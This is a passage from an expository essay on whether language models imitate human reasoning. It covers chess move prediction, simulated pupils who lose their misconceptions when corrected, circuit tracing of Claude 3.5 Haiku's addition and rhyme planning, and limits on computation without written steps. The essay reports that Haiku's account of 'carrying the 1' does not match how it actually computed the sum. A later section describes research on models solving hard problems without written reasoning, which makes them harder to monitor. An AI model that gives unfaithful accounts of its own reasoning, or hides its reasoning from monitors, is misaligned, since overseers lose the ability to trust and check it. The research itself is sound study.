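For moves that fork the king and queen, this average moved 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. For knight forks, one early head contributed about equally at every rating, while the contributions of two later heads grew four- to eightfold. At least one of those later heads seems to pick out squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces.

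When Maia-3 is given a low rating, some specialized computations therefore have little influence on its move. This is closer to a player who doesn't look for knight forks than the probe results for Maia-2 would suggest. Litman also notes that the shift toward deeper layers parallels a finding that people plan further ahead as they become more expert. But a deeper layer doesn't necessarily correspond to a later move, since blunders shifted deeper too, and checkmates in one, two and three moves all shifted by similar amounts.

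For comparison, *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) describes an explicit model of how a player reasons in 4-in-a-row, a larger relative of tic-tac-toe. Before each move, the model randomly ignores some of the patterns on the board to simulate inattention, which is how it accounts for overlooked threats. It then explores the most promising sequences of moves, drops the poor ones, and chooses the move that leads to the best result.

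Grade 3 requires this kind of process, but an ordinary neural network predicted people's moves better. On games by more than a million users of a mobile app, the network's average log loss was 1.87 per move, while the cognitive model's was 0.30 higher. The network received only the current board and had no built-in search. Results in chess are similar. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a predictor that can search longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. In Monroe and colleagues' comparison, this search raised the share of human moves Allie predicted correctly from 55.7% to only 55.9%.

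Neither result rules out search by people or within the networks. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the network to find situations that their cognitive model handled badly. One of the resulting changes, which gave more weight to defense, closed about a tenth of the gap. The rest may reflect steps in people's reasoning that the researchers have not yet identified.

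## Imitating the reasoning of a struggling pupil

We can't tell from a record of chess moves whether a player missed a threat or misjudged it. Pupils' arithmetic is easier to interpret, because pupils often write down their steps and many of their errors follow rules. In 1980, Brown and VanLehn described a catalog of systematic subtraction errors, or "bugs", drawn from thousands of students' work. A rule-based model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* accounted for about two-thirds of the errors ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 problems, excluding slips in recalling number facts.

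Written working therefore provides a fairly direct test of grade 3. We can compare a model's steps, including its mistakes, with a pupil's. Each line the model writes also becomes input for the next, so its written steps can affect its answer. A match isn't conclusive, since the network may compute each line in a way no pupil would.

### Reproducing, stating and applying an error

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 27 = 35. In the units column she took 2 from 7 instead of borrowing a ten, and in the tens column she took 2 from 5. Ben Zeev describes this common error as the smaller-from-larger bug.

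A model can reproduce the pupil's answer by outputting 35, or state her rule by outputting that she always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. To apply the rule consistently, it would have to give the answers she would give to new problems, including the ones she gets right.

Her answer to this one problem isn't enough to tell which rule she used. A pupil who borrows a ten but forgets to reduce the tens column computes 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3, and also gets 35. The table compares the two rules on four problems.

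| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrows without reducing the next column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 44 |
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 325 − 30 | 295 | 315 | 395 |

The third problem needs no borrowing, so both pupils get it right. Correct answers like these are also evidence of how a pupil is reasoning. A test for AI tutors in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026) uses eight subtraction answers that all fit the smaller-from-larger rule. The only two correct answers are to the two problems that need no borrowing, a pattern that carelessness would not explain.

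An independent solver could get 46 for the second problem by finding the correct answer, 34, and adding 12. The amount to add is twice the difference between the units digits (9 − 3 = 6), and the pupil writes that difference in the units column. For this error, adjusting the correct answer therefore takes more work than following her rule. Adjustment is an easier way to imitate forgetting to reduce the next column, because in the two-digit problems that error always adds ten to the correct answer.

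In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) turned 101 documented faulty rules into programs that produce a pupil's answers and working. They tested nine language models on several tasks.

| Task | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7% |
| Give the pupil's answer, from a description of the faulty rule | 32.3% |
| Give the pupil's answer, from one mistake on a problem of the same form | 56.1% |
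| The same, when the two problems have different forms | 40.5% |
| The same, with the pupil's working also shown | 46.5% |

The models did worse when given the rule in words than when given a single example of it. Some errors in the last three tasks may be due to ambiguity, since several rules can produce the same wrong answer. The pupil's working often shows which rule the pupil used, because it distinguishes "12 − 7" from "7 − 2" even though both give 5.

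One model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the pupil's answer to problems of the same form 77% of the time but solved only 65% of them. It apparently reached the pupil's answer to some problems that it could not solve, which an independent solver could not do. However, it may have been copying a pattern specific to one kind of problem. When the form changed, for instance from evaluating √(x² + 25) to finding the straight-line distance of a walk, its accuracy fell to 57%.

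A faithful model of a pupil shouldn't be perfectly consistent either. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes "bug migration", in which a pupil replaces one faulty rule with another within a short time.

Matching the general look of pupils' errors is easier. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, experts who didn't know which errors were real found the model-generated ones functionally indistinguishable from students' own. This result covers only the errors themselves, not the reasoning that led to them.

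### Thinking aloud in chemistry

A more demanding comparison uses what learners say while they work. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) uses recordings of ten students, nearly all undergraduates, who talked through chemistry problems while using tutoring software. The students had to convert between quantities of different substances. The data contained 630 remarks, each followed by a step that the software marked right or wrong.

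The researchers told GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the student's next remark. The prompt contained either the previous remark alone or that remark along with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. To measure coherence, they converted the text to vectors and compared each remark with what came before it. The model's remarks were more similar to the preceding context than the students' were, with cosine similarity higher by 0.22 for the short context and 0.44 for the long one.

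They were also much longer. Where one student said only "Two atoms", the model wrote that it would lay the problem out step by step and then explained how to solve all of it. It did much the same where a student had just decided to ask for a second hint.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36% of the next steps right, but the model's estimated chance of success averaged 69% with the short context and 83% with the long one. The additional context barely helped the model tell which steps would succeed. In a random pair of one successful and one failed step, the model gave the successful step the higher probability 57% of the time with the long context and 53% with the short one, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same faults.

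These are failures to imitate a novice's working, but the prompt did little to prevent them. Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept it short and told the model nothing about how novices reason. The results therefore show what GPT-4.1 does by default when asked to act as a novice, and a fuller description of a particular student might have produced a closer imitation.

### Keeping a mistake under correction

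Another way to test whether a simulated pupil has a misconception is to correct it. If the pupil who wrote 35 hears that she needs to borrow when the lower digit is larger, she may see her mistake. But if her teacher tells her to line up the columns, which she already does, she has no reason to change her method.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, call this property misconception faithfulness. They gave seven models a problem and a pupil's wrong answer, told them to play the pupil, and then gave one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the real misconception, addressed a different one from the same area of mathematics, or said only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of simulated pupils who switch to the correct answer in these three cases, the selective flip score is

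SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A pupil who changes her answer only when the feedback addresses her error scores 1, and one who reacts the same way to any correction scores 0. The table shows results for three of the models on problems from MalruleLib.

| Model | Switched after relevant feedback | After irrelevant feedback | After "wrong" alone | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
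| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference. Do and colleagues conclude that the models abandon the pupil's belief at any sign of a correction and solve the problem again from their own knowledge. For example, after feedback about the wrong misconception, Qwen3-80B-Thinking corrected its answer on the grounds that absolute values can't be negative, although only the relevant feedback had mentioned this.

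The test has a weakness, because the prompt gave the models the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it. An answer of 35 alone doesn't show which of the two rules she follows. In a further experiment, the models first had to explain the wrong answer in the pupil's voice. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fit the intended misconception, but then dropped it as readily as before.

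The score also depends on an assumption about how a real pupil would react. Some pupils who hear that an answer is wrong will check their work and find the mistake themselves, so a perfect score of 1 may not be realistic.

### Competence leakage

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies simulated pupils that teachers practiced on in conversation. The pupils' instructions spelled out what they knew and which errors they made. One pupil, Raphael, is a third-grader who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and has just written 325 − 74 = 351.

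When a teacher asked how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, though his faulty rule gives 315. Another time he said he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, though he was supposed to be unaware that this was a mistake. Xu and colleagues call such lapses competence leakage. The first is knowledge leakage, and the second is metacognition leakage.

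They examined 3,339 remarks by simulated pupils in 130 conversations and classified the places where a pupil departed from its instructions.

| Task | Remarks | Violations | Knowledge leakage (share of violations) | Metacognition leakage (share of violations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-grade addition | 958 | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Third-grade subtraction | 1,768 | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
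| Fifth-grade science | 613 | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

The researchers chose these conversations because each contained at least one violation, so the table doesn't show how often simulated pupils slip in general. When pupils slipped in subtraction and science, they were usually too competent, while leakage made up less than half of the violations in the addition conversations.

Xu and colleagues then recreated the situations that had led to leakage in subtraction and science. GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils in both tasks, broke Raphael's profile again in 62% of trials when it received only the teacher's last question. The rate was 90% when its instructions included the earlier conversation, 88% when the researchers replayed the conversation turn by turn, and 70% when the model generated the pupil's replies anew. In the science task, the rate rose from 22% for a single question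 to between 33% and 47%. Testing with isolated questions would therefore miss much of the leakage.

In Xu and colleagues' test, more capable models generally repeated the violations less often, whereas in Do and colleagues' test, better problem solvers were less faithful. This may be because Xu and colleagues gave their models a detailed profile, which a capable model can follow more closely, while Do and colleagues' models had to work out the misconception themselves. But more reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which broke the profile slightly more often in the conversations with high reasoning effort than without reasoning.

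### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying difficulty a competence paradox, in which developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. The paper traces this difficulty to "prior-knowledge entanglement". A model can't forget a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its reasoning when it plays a novice.

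They set three requirements for a simulated pupil. First, it should apply its misconception wherever relevant. Second, its mistakes should follow from what it supposedly knows and stay consistent across similar problems and throughout a conversation. Third, it should perform at the pupil's normal level outside the misconception. Raphael's answer of 295 fails the first requirement, and a Raphael who also got 58 − 23 wrong would fail the third.

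The paradox makes grade 3 harder to achieve but doesn't rule it out. As with the overlooked threats in chess, the network can be able to borrow, as long as that ability plays no part in the pupil's answer.

Some models openly use the correct solution to work out a pupil's mistake. *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* (Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 240 pieces of written reasoning in which DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 made up wrong options for multiple-choice questions. The models typically solved the problem first. For example, when the problem was to simplify (6 + 9m)/3, a model found 2 + 3m, then imagined a pupil who divides only the 6 and gets 2 + 9m. Including the correct answer in the prompt made the models' wrong options match those written by experts 8% better.

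Starting from the correct solution is partly independent solving, since no pupil who makes the mistake starts there. But the model then carries out the faulty procedure instead of adjusting the final result. The task also encourages the model to find the correct answer, because a wrong option has to differ from it. A model that only had to continue a pupil's homework would have less reason to solve the problem correctly first.

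### Training on mistakes

If training made the models too competent, further training might make them better pupils. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, developed a method called MISTAKE that requires no examples of pupils' work:

1. A model proposes wrong answers to a question. If the question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, one such answer might be 17.
2. It infers a misconception that would explain the answer, such as thinking that the range is the largest number.
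3. It simulates a pupil with that misconception and sees what answer results.
4. If the original wrong answer comes back, the example gets more weight in further training.

After this training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the option matching a given misconception 44.4% of the time, up from 40.8%. Its score for inferring misconceptions rose from 0.178 to 0.204, where 1 would mean it always ranked the true misconception first. The check in step 4 helped more with generating wrong options, raising the share that matched an expert's from 22.6% to 37.1%.

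These are modest gains, and larger models had the same difficulty. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the problems but picked the answer that fit the misconception only 66.3% of the time. The check also can't identify a unique rule, because either of the two faulty subtraction rules would pass for 52 − 27 = 35.

Do and colleagues trained models on invented examples of pupils who change their minds only after relevant feedback. This raised Qwen3-4B's selective flip score by 0.555 on problems from MalruleLib and by 0.25 on a set of multiple-choice questions. The behavior carried over from one set of problems to the other. A model can therefore learn to stick to a pupil's mistake when the feedback is irrelevant. But it could learn this by solving the problem, judging whether the feedback is relevant and then deciding what the pupil should say, which would still be independent solving.

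*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of real people to train Qwen3-4B on many learners together, and then to make a separate version for each of 60 individuals. The table shows how well each system matched a person's own behavior on new material. The chess figure is the share of moves the system predicted correctly, the English essay figure measures how closely its errors matched the person's, and the mathematics figure is the share of answers it predicted correctly from four options.

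| Subject | GPT-5.4 playing the learner | StudentSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 |
| English as a second language | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 |

In chess, StudentSim also beat Maia-2, which receives only a player's rating and scored 0.454. In one position, three players made three different moves, and StudentSim predicted all three, while Maia-2 predicted the same move for everyone. The advantage in mathematics is much smaller, about 26 answers out of 990 (15 pupils with 66 test problems each).

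StudentSim also did better after a tutor's guidance, correcting 92% of its pupils' wrong answers in mathematics, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. This measure counts a correct answer whether or not the real pupil reached it, so a model that just solved the problem again would score well. The gains in matching people's own moves and answers are better evidence of modeling the individual, but they still measure only output.

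### Assistants in the part of a pupil

Most of these systems are assistants told to play a role, and a teacher's correction is the kind of message that an assistant usually answers correctly and helpfully. Their failures therefore don't show how a base model would predict the next line of a real pupil's work.

Assistant training can also make a model worse at producing answers in the proportions a prompt asks for. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment that added the changes from this training to a base model a fraction at a time. The larger the fraction, the worse the model did. Predicting pupils' answers requires getting such proportions right, because even pupils with the same misconception don't always give the same answer.

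Base models might not do well, though. Borchers and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble is the training text, which contains many polished solutions by experts and few records of novices' hesitation, and base models learn from the same text.

The closest thing to a test of plain prediction comes from computer programming. In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 on the successive versions of programs that learners had run on an educational website. They gave the model a learned vector for each student but never asked it to play a role.

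The model's generated sequences resembled the real students' in how often an edit took the program further from its final form. Probes on its activations partway through a sequence also predicted, better than a shuffled control, whether the student would later backtrack and how many more attempts they would make. Most of these predictions got worse when the researchers swapped in another student's vector. The model had therefore learned something about how individual students work as well as what they produce. A profile of each student's habits could explain these results, since the tests don't show why a student backtracked.

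A similar test for arithmetic would give a base model a real pupil's worksheet and measure its probabilities for the next answer. If the sheet contains only 52 − 27 = 35, both 315 and 395 should be plausible answers to 325 − 30. Once the sheet also contains 63 − 29 = 46, a model that applies the pupil's rule should strongly prefer 315.

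## Comparing a model's steps with a writer's: addition and rhyme

The steps a model writes out don't show how its network computes each line, so researchers have to trace the computation inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) does this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. We have at least a rough idea of how people do two of the tasks it covers, adding two numbers and finishing a rhyming couplet.

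### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward blocks, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. For Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. They label a feature by reading texts that activate it.
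2. They run one prompt with these features in place of the feed-forward blocks. They keep the model's own attention and add corrections for whatever the features miss, so the output stays the same.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They discard minor contributions and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph.
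4. They suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the substitute network could reach the same output by a different method. The graph shows what information attention moved but not why, and nobody can interpret the corrections from step 2. In one deliberately garbled request, those corrections accounted for almost everything on the garbled words.

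Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. A tested attribution graph is therefore good evidence that a step takes place on a particular prompt, but weaker evidence that some other step doesn't.

### 36 + 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

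A pupil who adds in columns needs the carried ten to get 95 rather than 85. Haiku gets the tens digit from its estimate of the sum's size. The step it clearly shares with the pupil is recalling that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

Interventions supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Interfering with either path left the other mostly intact.

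The feature for 6 and 9 is also active where the writer probably did no addition. In a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. It gets the last digit by adding the 6 of 36 to the 9 of 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The writer presumably copied the year from the article, so the model reached the same token through a calculation the writer didn't make. This is independent solving with no adjustment needed.

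The sum 36 + 59 is similar, since most writers get it right and the model can use its own answer unchanged. The restaurant customer who never carries would write 85, but the paths traced in Haiku have no carrying step to skip. To write 85, a model with only these paths would have to lower its estimate of the sum's size by ten or change the answer at the end. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test a writer like him, so we don't know what Haiku would do.

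The prompt also doesn't say who is writing, and a line like "36+59=95" could come from a calculator. The result is evidence against the column method taught in school, but an adult doing the sum mentally might use another method, such as adding 60 and taking away 1.

### "Carried the 1"

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the column method.

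They attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but its method of adding is whatever training happened to produce. The explanation is an excellent prediction of what a school-taught person would write, but it doesn't describe how the network found the answer.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in later forward passes, and nothing guarantees that these use whatever produced the answer. They could reconstruct a plausible method from the answer alone. An explanation that omits a cause is also hard to interpret, because the later passes might have used that cause without mentioning it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models' explanations of their guesses about authors.

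Explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted another's behavior with and without seeing its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

But an explanation can help with this without describing the mechanism. Someone who believes that Haiku adds by carrying will correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right. They would be wrong only about its internal steps, for instance if they expected the tens digit to depend on a carry from the last-digit path. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether further training can make models describe their internal steps accurately.

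People's explanations can be wrong in the same way. The restaurant customer would probably say that he got £51 by adding up the prices, and he might sincerely describe the method he learned at school even if he used a different one. A model could match his answer and explanation while using different steps, or match his steps and explain them differently. So even with a writer's own account of his method, we may not know which steps to look for in the model.

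### Carries in other models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing openly available models. Researchers from several organizations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were features for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, so the result didn't depend on training a substitute network.

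Evidence on how models carry digits in addition is mixed. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier work into studies that find algorithms, including attention components that route carries, and studies that find a "bag of heuristics". *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for each digit position. After changing the units digit so that a ten should carry over, the researchers concluded that some other mechanism probably handles carries.

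*The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied longer sums, in which Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models added three numbers of 10 or 12 digits. Probes recovered the carry from the previous column from the models' activations, and attention seemed to gather this information before the feed-forward blocks refined it. A rough estimate of the total is enough to settle the tens digit of 36 + 59 but not a digit in the middle of a 12-digit sum, so Haiku's shortcut may be specific to short sums.

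Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, comes closest to testing whether a model follows the addition procedure taught in school. Dalton gave Olmo-3-7B sums of up to six digits and could read the carries from its activations with probes. Using pairs of problems that differed in whether a particular column received a carry, Dalton then tried to make the model treat one problem as if it had the other's carry. If the model added column by column, only that column's digit should change.

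Replacing the activations just before the column's calculation didn't produce the expected answer in any of 64 pairs. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 12.5% of pairs. Dalton acknowledges that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, so the carries may still affect the answer. Written carries had a clearer effect. Hiding the lines that computed and used a carry disrupted the finished model's answers more than hiding random pairs of lines did.

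Dalton compares a network's steps with the textbook procedure, which real people don't always follow. None of these studies compares a network's steps with a record of how particular people added.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising such a line, where the model writes one word after another and looks for a rhyme when it reaches the end, from planning it, where the model chooses "rabbit" in advance and picks the earlier words to lead up to it.

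Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both the "rabbit" and "habit" features. The "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable in the middle of the second line, through features for comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changes the structure of the line as well as its last word. They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at each position in the prompt. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

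When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It did this even when the word broke the rhyme. After a first line ending in "delight", for example, it wrote about shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green". However, they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans, or the model doesn't always plan.

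### Rhyme in open models

Later studies agree that models often represent the coming rhyme early, but disagree about how much it shapes the line. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding the average difference between activations on first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

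Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered toward rhymes with "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words in the line already favored that rhyme.

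Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The effect at the last word is weaker evidence of a plan, because changing the activations there may change only the sound the model has to match, without affecting any choice of a rhyming word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. The model's representation of a planned word must cause it to write that word later and to write words that prepare for it. Qwen3 14B met this standard in a simple case. Before completing "Someone who handles financial records is", it had active features for "accountant", and suppressing such features made it worse at choosing "an" over "a".

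In couplets, steering the larger Qwen3 models toward a new rhyme succeeded about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhyming. The words leading up to the new rhyme didn't help much, since a steered model was as likely to reach it from the original words as from the new ones. The traces suggest that this is because the model typically retrieves the sound it needs from the end of the first line when it nears the end of the second, which is closer to improvisation than to planning.

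Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that models often don't use the rhyme information that probes can read at the line break. Probes could read the coming rhyme word there in the largest models of three families. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, 63% of Gemma 3 27B's lines switched to the other rhyme, while almost none of Qwen3 32B's or Llama 3.1 70B's did. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is the largest of the three.

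In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no plan at the line break in small models. When he injected a word there in Gemma 2 2B, the next line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but its rhyme didn't change. When he replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, 11 of 1,260 lines switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He doesn't think this refutes the Haiku result, because Haiku is a much larger model.

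### A poet's plan and a predictor's estimate

A poet who has a rhyme in mind chooses earlier words to suit it, so a predictor of poetry benefits from guessing the rhyme early. The rhyme word can serve as z in the formula for prediction. Suppose a model gives "rabbit" a probability of 60% and "habit" 40%, and that the next word is "like" 30% of the time in lines heading for "rabbit" and 5% of the time in lines heading for "habit". The probability of "like" is then

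0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

If "like" comes next, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 0.18/0.20, or 90%. Unlike a poet who has settled on "rabbit," a predictor needs to keep updating its estimate this way because it has no access to the poet's choice.

Features for both candidate words at the line break fit this description of a predictor, but they also fit a poet who is still deciding. We could try to distinguish the two by having Haiku read couplets written by people and checking whether its candidates change as each word appears. If the candidates change and affect Haiku's predictions, the model would be tracking the writer's goal. That would be a narrow case of grade 2, since the goal is only a word.

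A model does not have to plan to predict verse well. Qwen3 14B often finds a rhyme with little planning, and training on existing text rewards further planning only weakly. Hanna and Ameisen explain that if a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to lower the loss.

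An assistant trained on its own output has to continue from the beginnings it writes, even poor ones. In Maar and colleagues' tests, instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on planning than their base versions, although base models showed some planning too. Haiku's planning may therefore come from its later training as an assistant as well as from predicting what poets wrote.

So far, the resemblance to a poet's steps is too general for grade 3. Maar and colleagues cite research showing that people plan words ahead when they speak, but they don't compare models with people composing verse. Unlike Haiku, which is given a fixed first line, a poet can also write the second line first or change "grab it" to allow a better rhyme.

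To compare the two directly, researchers could ask poets to think aloud as they finish the same first lines as the model, and record which rhymes the poets consider and when they choose one. They could then forbid the chosen word halfway through and see whether the poets and the model repair the line in the same way.

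## Reconstructing the unwritten thoughts behind a text

Most writers leave much of their thinking out of the finished text. Poets, for example, rarely write down the rhymes they reject. Someone who spends an hour writing 400 tokens averages nine seconds per token, while a model predicting that text has one forward pass for each. Some researchers try to close this gap by having models write out the missing thoughts. This helps the models learn, but it doesn't show that the generated thoughts match the writer's.

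### One pass per token

Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, at its own position and earlier ones. For example, the tenth layer at the last token can use the ninth layer's results from the first token, but not the eleventh's. The longest chain of steps behind a prediction therefore passes through each layer only once, even across the 400 forward passes. A longer text lets the network do more computation in parallel, but hardly any more in sequence.

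Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate a limit that doesn't depend on what counts as a layer. They break the network down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count how many must happen one after another to produce a token. For Google's Gemma 3 27B and a text of T tokens, the number is at most

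11,322 + 20 · log₂ T.

This comes to about 11,495 operations for 400 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072 tokens, so a text more than 300 times as long allows only about 1.5% more operations. The count grows slightly with length because attention sums contributions from all T positions, and summing them in pairs takes log₂ T rounds.

Generated reasoning tokens lift this limit. Each new token depends on the top layer's output and then enters the network again at the bottom. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens before its answer can therefore carry out a computation about 6,000 layers deep. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve strictly more problems with written steps than without them.

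A model predicting a finished text doesn't get this benefit, because the next token it receives is the writer's, whatever the model had worked out. It does benefit from any steps the writer wrote down, such as the intermediate results in a worked solution. But a one-line verdict on a book may rest on days of thought that the text doesn't contain.

### Hard problems without written steps

Models can nevertheless work out a great deal in a few steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in the research behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems estimated to take those students about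 six minutes.

Part of the improvement may come from a deeper network. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that the number of consecutive steps has grown slowly in openly available models, but some newer designs could increase it sharply. A looped transformer, for example, runs its activations through the same layers several times. Other designs feed activations back into the network without first turning them into words.

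Some news reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and Sheffield and colleagues think it could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. The difficulty of the problems rose almost sevenfold. Students' time needn't be proportional to network depth, but the comparison suggests that Astra may also make better use of each step.

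Better prediction is another possible cause. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that lower perplexity in a base model improves reasoning without written steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. We would expect this if training on text rewards a model for working out what writers leave unsaid, though other explanations are possible.

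But the results don't make emulation more likely. A student may spend 40 minutes trying one approach after another, but a network with a limited number of steps has little room to repeat them all in order. It might try several approaches at once, or recall a result that the student had to derive. It could then predict the student's answer by solving the problem independently.

### Text as compressed thinking

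*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. When people read a research paper, they partly undo this compression by working out the reasons for each claim. Ruan and colleagues train a model to do something similar by writing a latent thought Z for each chunk of text X.

The latent thoughts are written as text. For example, one web page in the dataset explains a statistical method and tells the reader to subtract the average from the data first. The latent thought for this passage explains that the calculated variances would otherwise be misleading.

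The probability of a text is the sum of p(Z, X) over all possible thoughts, as in the earlier formula that summed over facts about the writer. There are far too many thoughts to add up, so the method raises a lower bound instead:

log p(X) ≥ E_q[log p(Z, X) − log q(Z | X)].

Here p(Z, X) is the probability the model gives to thought Z and text X together. After reading X, the model infers Z with probability q(Z | X), and E_q is the average over thoughts inferred this way.

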